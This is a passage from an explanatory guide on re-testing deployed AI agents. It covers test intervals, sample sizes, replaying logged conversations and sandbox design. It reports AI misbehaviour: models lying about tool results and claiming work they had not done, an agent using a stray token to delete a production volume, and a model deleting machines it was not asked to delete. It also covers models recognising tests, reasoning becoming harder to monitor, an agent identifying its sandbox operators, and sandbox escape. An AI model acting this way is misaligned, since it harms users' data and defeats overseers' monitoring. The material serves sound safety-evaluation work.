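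The formula also assumes that a broken property stays broken until the next test, however many demands fail in the meantime. But if the agent deletes a database, the company will notice and presumably repair the agent. With such repairs, a property that breaks once every ten years causes at most one accident every ten years. A yearly test with a one-in-ten chance of an equally bad accident causes as many on average, so the company would do better not to run it. No interval makes this test worthwhile, so the company needs a safer one.

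Some live tests, such as the Perpignan check flight, cause harm only if the safeguard has already failed. Each hidden failure is found once, either in a test or in a real demand, and testing more often only makes it more likely that a test finds it. A live test therefore gains very little unless a failure does less damage in the test than in a real demand, as when a crew leaves enough height to recover.

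Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely (1981), in *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing*, worked out an earlier version for US nuclear plants, where the drawback of testing was that the equipment could not respond to an emergency during the test. They found that the exact interval hardly matters near the best value. In one example the best interval was 447 hours, but anything from 287 to 697 hours kept the equipment's unavailability within 10% of the minimum. The same holds for the agent, because the formula has the same shape. Doubling or halving the best interval raises the total cost by 25%.

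Their method also covers tests that sometimes leave the equipment broken. Suppose that after one test in 100, someone forgets to switch a filter back on, and it stays off until the next test. This adds one percentage point to the share of time the equipment is broken, whether the company tests weekly or yearly. The company can reduce that share by quickly checking the filter after every test, but not by changing the interval.

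### How many cases each round needs

One proof test can show whether a valve closes, but an agent may ignore one warning in fifty and heed the rest. Each round of testing therefore needs many cases, and the number depends on how low a failure rate the company wants to confirm.

If the agent fails in a share p of cases, the chance that it passes all n independent cases is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, when the agent passes every case. The agent passed all 200 cases in March, so the limit is 1.5%. A single failure would have raised it to about 2.4%.

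Whether a bound of 1.5% is low enough depends on the number of demands. For one company with two demands a year, it means at most about one failure every 33 years, on average. A supplier whose agents face 20,000 demands a year across all its customers could see 300 failures a year. It might want a bound of 1 in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 test cases without a failure.

The number of cases also affects how quickly the company notices a loss. If an update leaves the agent failing 2% of the time, 50 cases have a 64% chance of catching it and 200 cases have a 98% chance. But running 50 new cases every week finds the loss after about one week on average, compared with about two weeks for 200 new cases every four weeks. If the smaller test misses the loss by chance, the next week's test may catch it. Repeating the test doesn't help with failures it could never reveal, such as those involving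 a tool that no test case uses, so the coverage formula counts only those failures.

Detecting a change takes more cases than confirming a low rate, because chance affects both rounds. Suppose the agent wrongly continued in 1% of cases last time and the true rate is now 2%. With 200 cases per round, the company would expect two failures and then four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The company needs about 2,300 cases per round to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the test's *power*) and only a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Detecting a rise from 1% to 5% takes only about 280 cases per round.

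The company can save some of this effort by measuring the baseline once with, say, 100,000 cases and comparing every later round with it. Each round then needs only about 1,000 cases to detect the rise from 1% to 2%. Comparing with a fixed baseline also catches a slow decline that looks harmless from one round to the next.

| Aim | Independent cases needed |
|---|---|
| Show that the failure rate is below 1.5% | 200, without a failure |
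| Show that it is below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000, without a failure |
| Show that it is below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000, without a failure |
| Detect a rise from 1% to 5% | about 280 per round |
| Detect a rise from 1% to 2% | about 2,300 per round |
| Detect a rise from 1% to 2% in any of 20 properties, with a strict correction for false alarms | about 4,400 per round for each property |

### False alarms

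The correction in the last row matters because a company usually tests more than one property. If it tests 20 properties every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect about one false alarm a week even if nothing changes. Staff will soon learn to ignore the alarms, even when one is real.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each property then triggers an alarm only if a result at least as extreme would occur by chance no more than 0.25% of the time. This reduces false alarms across the whole set to about one every 20 weeks, but nearly doubles the number of cases needed.

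The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. For each property, the tester calculates a p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed, and ranks the 20 p-values from smallest to largest. The limit is 0.25% for the smallest, 0.5% for the next, and so on up to 5% for the largest. The tester finds the largest p-value that is below its limit, then flags that property and every property with a smaller p-value. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among all alarms to about 5%. The method suits a company that can investigate a few suspicious results and doesn't want to miss a real loss.

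Repeating the test with new cases only for the properties that raise an alarm often takes fewer cases than applying the Bonferroni correction. The probability of two false alarms in a row for a property is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, the same as under the correction. However, a real change with an 80% chance of detection in each test has only a 64% chance of triggering both alarms. For a serious property, the company should restrict the agent's permissions after the first alarm and restore them only if the repeat test raises no alarm.

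### Failures too rare to find by sampling

When failures are very rare, a random sample contains almost none. *Importance sampling* tests more of the cases where failure is likely, then weights the results by how often each kind of case occurs in real use. Suppose that one real warning in 1,000 arrives while the agent is stuck on a broken login with a deadline approaching. The testers run 1,000 of these tense cases and 1,000 ordinary ones. The agent deletes data in 20 of the tense cases (2%) and none of the ordinary ones. Since tense cases make up only a thousandth of real warnings, the estimated overall failure rate is 2 in 100,000. Random sampling would need about a million cases to find 20 failures.

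A thousand ordinary cases with no failures bound the failure rate for such cases at only 0.3%, which is 150 times the estimate. Importance sampling is therefore good for measuring a weakness the testers already know about but poor for ruling out one they haven't thought of. The correction also requires knowing how common tense cases are in real use. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on self-driving cars and robots, warns that simulated tests can underestimate risk when the simulation differs from the real system or its surroundings.

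*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the probabilities of failures that haven't happened yet. An ordinary test records only whether the model failed, but this method measures how likely each prompt is to produce the bad behaviour, even if the chance is one in a million. It does so either by reading off the probabilities the model assigns to a particular answer or by sampling many answers to the same prompt.

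The riskiest prompt's chance of triggering a deletion rises in a regular pattern as the number of prompts grows. For example, the riskiest prompt in 100 might typically have a 1 in 10,000 (1 in 10^4) chance, and the riskiest in 1,000 a 1 in 100 (1 in 10^2) chance. The exponent halves, from 4 to 2. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a 1 in 10 chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 about a 1 in 3 chance. Jones and colleagues transform the probabilities so that this pattern becomes a straight line, then fit a line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend it.

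The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using at most 1,000 prompts, they forecast how likely the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce such instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers under different instructions. The average error was five percentage points, but this test used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it has tools.

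The method is attractive for re-verification because it can give early warning. If the agent's highest chance of ignoring a warning rises from one in a million to one in a thousand between March and June, the company can act before any test case fails. Jones and colleagues suggest using such forecasts during deployment to estimate how much longer it can continue at low risk, which would in effect be a calculated validity period. But the forecast relies on a line fitted to ten points, so it is sensitive to which prompts are in the test. The method also assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones, and the experiments only covered deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test.

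A long test without failures is weak evidence that failures are extremely rare, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. An observer with no prior belief about the software's reliability who sees it run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give it an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Critical aircraft systems were required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To give software an even chance of running that long without a failure, the observer would need to see a billion hours of failure-free testing, which is over 100,000 years. Knowing that the developers used good methods helps, but Littlewood and Strigini argued that there was too little evidence about how well those methods had worked to make up for the missing testing.

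Butler and Finelli reached similar figures at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), but they noted an exception that fits the database agent well. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so even a tiny failure rate per input soon leads to an accident. If a system receives only one input a month and testers can run each case in a tenth of a second, the test time falls from more than a million years to 16 days. Butler and Finelli warned that slow systems usually take longer to test and that someone has to judge every answer. Still, an agent that faces two dangerous warnings a year can face thousands a day in simulation. At five minutes each, 300,000 cases take 25,000 hours, or about a day with 1,000 copies in parallel.

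That may be affordable, but a clean result would be only as reliable as the test setup. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubts had shifted to the software that runs the tests and judges the results. If there is a 1% chance that the grading program overlooks a certain kind of deletion, another 100,000 clean results won't reduce that chance. The company should then spend its money on checking the grader. Littlewood and Strigini also denied others' claims that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

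### Failures that arrive with updates

Proof-test calculations assume that failures occur at a steady rate, which is roughly true of hardware. An AI agent doesn't wear out, so it mostly loses safety properties suddenly, when someone changes its model, instructions or tools.

The average is still correct if updates fall at random between tests. But if the company tests on the first of each month and its supplier usually updates the model on the second, a loss stays hidden for nearly a month instead of an average of half a month. An update can also make 1,000 agents on the same model all stop obeying warnings overnight, whereas 1,000 valves in a plant fail one at a time. A single night could therefore do far more harm with the agents, even if the yearly average is the same.

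The company can see many steps coming, though, and can time its tests around them. Suppose there are four model updates a year, each with a 2.5% chance of breaking the property, so that r is again 0.1. If the company runs a perfect test every three months, at times unrelated to the updates, the property is broken 1.25% of the time. Running each of the four tests one day after an update reduces this to about 0.03%, and testing each new version before switching to it reduces it to close to zero.

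Scheduled tests are then needed only for changes that nobody notices. If those changes cause a fifth of all losses, the r used to set the interval falls to 0.02. With a one-in-1,000 chance of harm per test, the best interval grows from five weeks to about twelve.

### Related cases and adaptive attackers

The sample sizes above assume independent cases, but test writers often produce large sets by rewording a few situations. Suppose the 200 March tasks consist of 20 situations in ten wordings each. If wording makes no difference to the agent, the 200 tasks count as only 20 cases, and the bound on the failure rate is 15% instead of 1.5%. If wording makes some difference, statisticians divide the number of cases by 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings per situation and ρ measures how similar the results within a situation are, from 0 to 1. With ρ = 0.5, the 200 tasks count as about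 36 independent ones, and the bound is about 8%. Running each task ten times shows how much the agent varies on that task but also adds no new situations.

A bound also applies only to the mix of cases in the test, and an attacker can choose a different mix. If one prompt in 100,000 makes the agent delete a database, ordinary users may never enter it. An attacker who finds it can use it every time and share it with others, so the failure rate in real use could rise from almost zero to nearly 100% in a day. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts don't cover attackers who adapt to the model. For properties that attackers want to break, the company should also record how much effort skilled testers need to break them, and treat a large drop in that effort as a failed test.

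### When the failure rate is unknown

The most serious objection to these calculations is that hardly anyone knows r, and an interval calculated from a guess can look more scientific than it is. Valve makers have decades of records from thousands of similar devices, whereas an AI agent may have a new model every few months and no comparable predecessor. Legal deadlines can't replace these calculations, since they mostly govern documents.

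Using a range for the failure rate shows that it is a guess, and often still settles the decision. In an example from Lofgren and colleagues, the rate might be about three times higher or lower than the best estimate. This puts the best interval between 894 and 2,828 hours, or roughly five to seventeen weeks, which rules out yearly testing. For the agent, suppose r is between 0.02 and 0.5, with two demands a year and a one-in-1,000 chance of harm per test. The best interval is then between about two and twelve weeks. If the company tests every five weeks, the total risk of harm will be at most about a third higher than with the ideal interval, even if r is at either end of its range.

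The company can narrow the range as it gains experience. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, has published guidelines for industrial plants on recalculating failure rates and test intervals from operating records. One common method treats the initial guess as data, for example by counting r = 0.1 as one loss in ten years. If the company then finds two losses in five years of operation, the combined record is three losses in fifteen years, so r doubles to 0.2 and the best interval shrinks from about five weeks to under four. Losses that the tests can't detect never enter this record, so a low estimate of r from a test with poor coverage is a reason to improve the test before lengthening the interval.

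## Replaying recorded use through the model

A company that needs hundreds of test cases can take many of them from its own records and replay them through the model without carrying out the model's new responses. If the database agent received a warning in February, the company can give today's agent the same conversation up to the warning and see what it does next. If the agent tries to delete the database, the company learns of the fault without losing its data.

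### How OpenAI turns old conversations into a forecast

OpenAI uses replay to predict how a new model will behave before releasing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. They keep each conversation up to that message and remove everything after it.
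3. The new model writes the next response, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
4. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed.
5. A grading model with fixed instructions labels each kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad responses is the forecast for real use.
6. After the release, the same graders label the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

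The forecast depends on the random choice in step 1. Developers often test with prompts selected for difficulty. For example, OpenAI's Challenging Prompts set contains real messages that made earlier models misbehave. A model that fails on 10% of these might fail one ordinary user in 100 or one in 100,000. With a random sample, if 30 in 100,000 replayed responses are bad, about the same share should be bad in real use, provided the replay is realistic and users haven't changed what they ask.

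### Re-checking a model already in service

Williams and colleagues built the method for models about to be released. The same steps should also work for re-checking deployed systems, though this is an inference they did not test. The operator would replay fresh recordings through the deployed system, apply the same graders as last time and compare the rates.

For common behaviours, grading the real responses in the logs is simpler, because a replay adds its own errors. Replay is more useful when a situation is rare. The log contains only one response to February's warning, and an agent that ignores one warning in fifty would probably have stopped that time. The company can replay the warning 200 times, and it can also test new instructions on old situations before using them with real users.

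Replaying two sets of recordings, the one from March and a fresh one, helps to separate a change in the system from a change in its work:

| Failure rate on the March recordings | Failure rate on fresh recordings | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No sign of a loss |
| Higher | Higher | The system has changed |
| Unchanged | Higher | Users now bring harder situations |
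| Higher | Unchanged | The system has become worse at situations that are now less common |

Some differences will be due to chance. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for finding the step that caused an agent's failure, controls for this with a placebo. Researchers return to one step, substitute a different action and let the agent continue. As the placebo, they also replay the agent's original action from the same step, because the agent may succeed on a second run even without the substitution. An operator can do the same by replaying each recording through both the old and new versions, instead of comparing the new version's response with a single logged one.

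*NovaFabric* (2026), a tool for recording and replaying agent runs, does not guarantee that calls to a hosted model will repeat exactly, because the model may have changed by the next month. An operator using a hosted model should therefore set its baseline by collecting many responses to each recording while the old version is still available.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about what a tool had returned. They registered their forecasts before the release but replaced them in April, after improving the replay software. They had not yet looked at the real rates, so the forecasts were made blind, though not entirely before the release. The forecasts for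 GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

The simplest prediction is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. For disallowed content, when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Across all tracked categories, replay was right in 84% of such cases.

Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, where the prompts gave the same result for every model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, replay scores nine out of ten and Challenging Prompts scores seven out of ten. The misses still count against Challenging Prompts, because extremist content did become more common with two of the three new models.

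Replay also gives an actual rate. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 might come out as 15 or as 6.7. The results for GPT-5.4 include some much larger errors:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
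| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have completed work it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found it by running their audit on a simulated release of that model. This is encouraging, but it covers only one, fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4 the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Anyone relying on it would have thought the problem almost solved, when it had tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

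Overall, replay did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. It was closer to the real rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. It beat rate estimates from Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories, but the researchers corrected errors in that comparison after seeing the outcomes and do not treat it as confirmed.

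Replay's lack of an overall gain over assuming that nothing has changed matters less for re-verification than for forecasting. That assumption is often accurate, but it can never be used to detect the loss of a safety property. Replay detected the tripling in lies about tools, which the assumption would have missed. Still, with typical errors of 1.5, a rise from 10 to 13 in 100,000 should prompt little more than a closer look.

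### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the live product or because users have started doing different things. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on recordings of its own conversations. They made three comparisons:

- **Environment:** GPT-5.4 replayed on its own recordings, compared with its real rate. The situations are the same, so a difference points to the replay environment.
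- **Situations:** GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's recordings, compared with GPT-5.4 replayed on its own. The environment is the same, so a difference points to changes in use.
- **Full error:** GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's recordings, compared with GPT-5.4's real rate. This is the error of the actual forecast.

The two causes of error can partly cancel out. Suppose a behaviour's real rate is 30 in 100,000, replaying the model's own recordings gives an estimate of 10, and replaying the older recordings gives 20. The environment reduces the estimate to a third of the real rate and the older situations double it, so the final forecast is two-thirds of the real rate.

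In the study, the environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replayed responses with different software from the live product's, a problem they say they have since fixed. Tools that depend on changing outside information, such as web search, are harder to reproduce.

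An operator replaying its own recent recordings mostly avoids outdated situations, but the environment still causes errors. The operator can measure these errors by replaying an unchanged system and comparing the result with the logs. OpenAI did this in its system card (a published safety report) for GPT-5.6, by replaying GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations. The median error was again 1.5, and several differences were too large to be explained by chance.

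OpenAI then compared replay results for the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with replay results for GPT-5.5, so that flaws affecting both would partly cancel. But it had changed its replay software so much since the previous release that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. An operator that improves its replay environment should therefore rerun the old model on the old recordings in the new environment. Otherwise, it may mistake the effect of the improvement for a change in the agent.

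The study's results also support re-checking between releases. For the typical category, the weekly rate of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in service than it did from one model to the next, although the biggest changes came with new models. OpenAI had updated instructions and made other adjustments during these periods, so the finding doesn't show that a model's behaviour drifts by itself. But an operator wants to know about those changes too, and would miss them by testing only when the model's name changes. Williams and colleagues concluded that recent recordings probably give better forecasts than a sample spread over many months.

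### When the agent needs tools

An agent's response may include hundreds of tool calls, each depending on earlier results. The agent can't safely use the real tools during a replay, and the files and databases it originally used may have changed since.

The simplest solution is to give the model the recorded tool results. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a "mock replay" in which a new model investigates an old database problem using the results its predecessor received, and the operator compares their conclusions. This works as long as the new model makes the same calls. If the old agent stopped at a warning but the new one searches for a password, the record has no result for that search, so the replay can't show what the new model would do next, even though the company needs to know.

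A *tool simulator*, usually another AI model, fills the gap by inventing a plausible response. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. They gave the simulator four aids:

- **The original conversation**, so that the same call gets the same result and a similar call gets a plausible variation. This also reproduces temporary faults such as a lost connection, which often lead to misbehaviour.
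- **A copy of the code as it was at the time**, where the simulator can actually run commands that don't need a network.
- **A searchable collection of past tool calls and results** from other conversations.
- **Read-only access to network services**, to find out what a real call would probably have returned.

They then showed GPT-5.4 the start of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the aids, it chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

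This result shows that GPT-5.4 could no longer tell which ending was real, but not that an agent would behave the same way with simulated tools. A small mistake in a simulated response could change an agent's next action without the judge noticing. The simulator was also GPT-5.4, so it may have had the same blind spots as the judge. The researchers had also adjusted the instructions for both over eight rounds. An average over 120,000 tasks is also weak evidence about the few in which an agent tries something dangerous. The original conversation may be least helpful in those cases, because the new agent has done something its predecessor did not.

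Some more direct evidence suggests that behaviour in replay carries over to real use. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks with simulated tools, the rates of misbehaviour were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. Replay also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would seriously misbehave more often than GPT-5.5, for example by deleting cloud data without asking, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size in its staff's real use. Some of the recordings came from a pre-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prediction was not based only on an older model's use.

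One of the real cases closely resembles the database agent's problem. A user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When the model couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost.

An operator can also check a simulator by giving it tool calls whose real results are on record. *AgentOrch* (2026) did this one call at a time, with no model choosing the actions, and found that the simulated side effects matched the real ones 99.3% of the time. This check only works for calls that someone has already made with the real tools, so it probably won't cover an agent's first attempt to delete a storage volume.

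The result of a replay also depends on what the operator compares. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-ran the recorded code from 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The printed text, database changes and test results all matched the original in 42 runs. Resetting the random-number generator before every step raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches without resetting were in messages about expired logins, and 66 runs matched without resetting when Liu and Lu ignored the text. In four runs, though, the text and test results matched but the database contents differed. For the database agent, the company should therefore compare the database contents as well as the messages on the screen.

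### Whether a model recognises a replay as a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*. Replay should reduce it, because the conversation came from a real user. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways with GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
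| A separate copy of the model classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's written reasoning says it is being evaluated for safe behaviour | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in tests of safe behaviour; none found in tests of ability |
| The model reasons about how someone will check or grade it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The model could easily spot conventional tests because they contained exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution". Real conversations that the model mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

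These rates are averages over ordinary chats. A conversation in which an agent holds a production password and receives a warning about deletion may look far more like a test, so an operator would need to measure recognition on such cases separately. A low recognition rate also does not prove that the model behaves as it would in live use, since the replay may differ from live use in other ways.

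### Public conversations as a substitute for private logs

Outside researchers usually can't see a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated their test with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. People had agreed to share these chats in exchange for free access to older ChatGPT models. The researchers replayed 100,000 of the conversations with each of three newer models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private recordings. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

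*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the trial to five models. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its real one, even though the models in the original chats never had that fault, so replaying old conversations can reveal new problems. But raw prediction errors were about 37 times as large for behaviours involving tools and longer tasks as for the other categories. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, so the dataset contains little of the work agents do.

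Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0, although predictions about concealed uncertainty became roughly three times worse. OpenAI ran these trials with its own safety software in place, so an outsider without it might get different results.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers, with an OpenAI model as judge. Their ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulating high-risk conversations. They were unsure whether the match meant that ordinary chats predict serious misbehaviour or that both methods mainly measure general quality. They warned that the judge might favour OpenAI's models.

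A start-up with a new database agent and no logs could use WildChat to help check how politely the agent refuses a request, but WildChat is a poor source of cases about deleting databases.

### What replay can miss

Replay can only find failures that occur in the sample. OpenAI says its method can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million. They suggest a form of importance sampling, which works only if the recordings contain the right kind of risk, and say developers still need adversarial tests for rare disasters.

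The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. It found none in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. Even if the audit reliably catches anything that appears ten times, as the researchers assumed, this result rules out only new kinds of misbehaviour more common than about 3 in 100,000.

Old recordings also can't show how people will use tools built later. Williams and colleagues recommend recent recordings but caution that their results don't show that the method works when a model's capabilities expand suddenly. When OpenAI used replay before releasing GPT-5.5, it noted that the results reflected one point in time and that user traffic and its own processing had since drifted. A replay result therefore needs a validity period, like any other test result.

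The method replays only one response, although some failures develop over several. For example, a user may argue with a refusal until the model complies. If the recording already contains that argument, replay can test the next response, but it can't show how the user would have reacted to a different response. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. This is reassuring about the average rates they measured, but less so about rare failures that need a long build-up.

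Some graders need to read a model's reasoning to tell deception from an honest mistake. Williams and colleagues think this reasoning is generally readable for now, but warn that later models may reason less clearly or learn to hide their intentions. There are already signs of a decline, with OpenAI reporting that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In September 2026, OpenAI also reported that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. If the grader relied on Astra's reasoning, some of that drop could be due to misbehaviour the grader missed.

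Replaying recorded use also raises privacy concerns. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allowed it to use their data to improve its models, removed identifying details automatically and published only overall results. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software, so the forecasts may not hold for those uses. A database agent's recordings may contain customer records and working passwords. Replacing these with invented ones protects customers, but an obviously fake password could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

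### Replaying the database agent's warnings

With two warnings a year, the company has only four real ones after two years. Replaying each one 50 times gives 200 responses but still covers only four situations. If the agent always responds the same way to a given situation, four passes rule out only a failure rate above about 53%. If a supplier has 20,000 warnings a year across its customers and its agent stops at every one in a replay, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate below about 1.5 in 10,000.

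The smaller company can add cases by editing ordinary recordings. It takes recordings of 200 different tasks in which the agent was about to change a database and inserts an invented but realistic warning before the change, leaving the task and the user's wording as they were. If the agent stops every time, the upper limit on its failure rate for this mix of tasks is 1.5%. The company should report the edited cases separately from the four real warnings, in case the agent treats them differently.

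OpenAI cuts its recordings after a user's message, but a warning usually comes from a tool while the agent is working. The company should therefore cut each recording just after the warning, then load the agent's current instructions and tools. A simple program can check whether the agent's next command would delete anything, without interpreting the agent's reasoning. If the agent first lists files or checks a setting, a tool simulator supplies the results and the replay continues.

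Stopping the replay after one command would miss failures like the one at PocketOS, where the agent hit a login problem, found a token and then deleted the volume. A company with a recording of such an incident should start the replay at the login problem, let the agent continue for many steps and count any use of a token it wasn't given as a failure. The company should add every real incident or near miss to the set, because it knows these situations can occur.

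The company should also test the harness, the program surrounding the model. *NovaFabric* has a mode that replays the model's recorded replies and the tools' recorded results, so only the harness runs again. This could reveal that the harness fails to pause because the agent has worded its request for approval differently.

Since a replay can't delete the real database, the company can run one before every update and as often as its budget allows in between. But a tool simulator may reproduce the company's mistaken beliefs. PocketOS thought its token had limited powers. A simulator built on that belief would have blocked the deletion, and the data would have looked safe in the replay. To find out what the token can do, the company has to check its permissions with the cloud provider.

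## Testing in a sandbox, and what happens when the sandbox leaks

A *sandbox* is an isolated imitation of the live environment in which the agent's commands actually run. If the database agent ignores a warning there, it deletes a copy of the database. In a replay, by contrast, the records run out as soon as the agent does something new, and a simulator has to make up what happens next.

Every sandbox combines real parts with imitations, and the combination determines what a test can show and what it can damage. The builder has to decide whether the software, files, credentials, network and people around the agent will each be real, copied, faked or left out. If a script approves every command instantly, the test can't show whether the agent would wait for a slow human. If someone copies a configuration file without removing the working password in it, the agent may be able to get into the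 real database.

### Building one for the database agent

The company wants today's agent in an environment that looks like production but contains nothing of value.

| Part | What goes into the sandbox | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions, harness and filters | The versions and settings now in use | Otherwise the result describes a different agent |
| Database | A full-size copy with invented customers | Real records could leak, and a tiny database looks like a test |
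| Credentials | New ones that work only inside | A real password would give access to production |
| Cloud provider | An imitation of its interface, with permissions that match the real account | A deletion that would succeed in production has to succeed here too |
| Person who approves commands | A script that approves, refuses or takes an hour to answer | The agent may behave differently while it waits |
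| Network | No route out, but local copies of the software packages and manuals the agent needs | The agent can do normal work without reaching anyone |

A rented model complicates the last row, because each step needs a response from the supplier's servers. The company can keep the harness outside the sandbox, where it can exchange messages with the supplier. The harness then passes only the agent's commands into the sandbox, where they run on a machine with no outside connection.

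The company then builds the demand into an ordinary job. It might ask the agent to clear old tables from the staging database, and make the login fail halfway through. A nearby file holds a token that would get the agent past the failed login, but the token belongs to another team and controls the production copy. The token is a *decoy* that the agent has no legitimate reason to use, so any use counts as a failure. A warning appears before any deletion.

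The company should record whether the agent opened the file, used the token and deleted anything. If it only checked the database afterwards, an agent that used the token and then happened to stop would get the same mark as one that reported the problem straight away. The company has to keep these records on a machine the agent can't reach.

After each run, the company restores everything from a saved image, including the agent's notes and any storage that several runs share. Otherwise, a file one agent leaves behind could change what the next one does, and the runs would no longer count as independent cases.

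Before each round, the company should check that the sandbox can detect a failure and that programs inside it can't reach anything outside. To test detection, the company can run an agent instructed to ignore every warning. If the records show that this agent passed, the recording or the grading is broken. To test containment, the company can have a harmless program inside the sandbox try to contact a server the company owns. The attempt should fail.

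Traces of the testers can also reveal to an agent that it is in a sandbox. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an open-source agent, OpenClaw, that worked out the institute's name from inside a sandbox despite some countermeasures. It also identified one of the operators and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. The company should search its copy for staff names, test labels and old logs before running an agent in it.

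At each later check, the company loads the current model, instructions and permissions, reruns the old cases for comparison and adds some new ones. At five minutes each, 200 cases take about 17 hours on one machine, so even weekly checks are practical.

### Siren, a test with a deliberate way out

This design relies on the sandbox containing the agent. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) studied what agents do when the sandbox has a gap. Their test, Siren, gives an agent routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and puts something outside that would help it finish. Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before deployment.

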